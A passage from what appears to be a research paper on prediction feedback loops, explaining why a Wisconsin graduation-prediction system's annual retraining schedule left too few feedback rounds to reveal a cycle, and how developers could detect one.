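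### Why a deployed system's records may not reveal a cycle

None of the three field studies compared the predictions of successive retrained models, so none could have detected a cycle. Even that comparison might have revealed little in Wisconsin, because the state trained new models every year but only on students whose graduation outcomes it already knew. For example, the 8th-grade model for 2020–21 used students who were in 8th grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

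The first available scores are from 2013–14. If the state always followed the same schedule, the 8th-grade model for 2018–19 was the first whose training data could include students who had received scores. The students scored by that model were due to graduate in 2023, the year the system ended. About ten years of annual retraining therefore allowed only about one full round of feedback.

A cycle on this schedule would also have been very slow. If graduation responded linearly to the predictions, training on five cohorts with this delay would converge for b between about −1.2 and 1. At the lower limit, each swing up and down in the predictions would take 14 years, which is longer than the system existed.

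The developer of a system that retrains more often could look for a cycle by saving every model and running all of them on the same set of cases. If the predictions for some cases kept returning to earlier values, the developer could check whether feedback was the cause by holding one model in place for those cases, as in the resort example.
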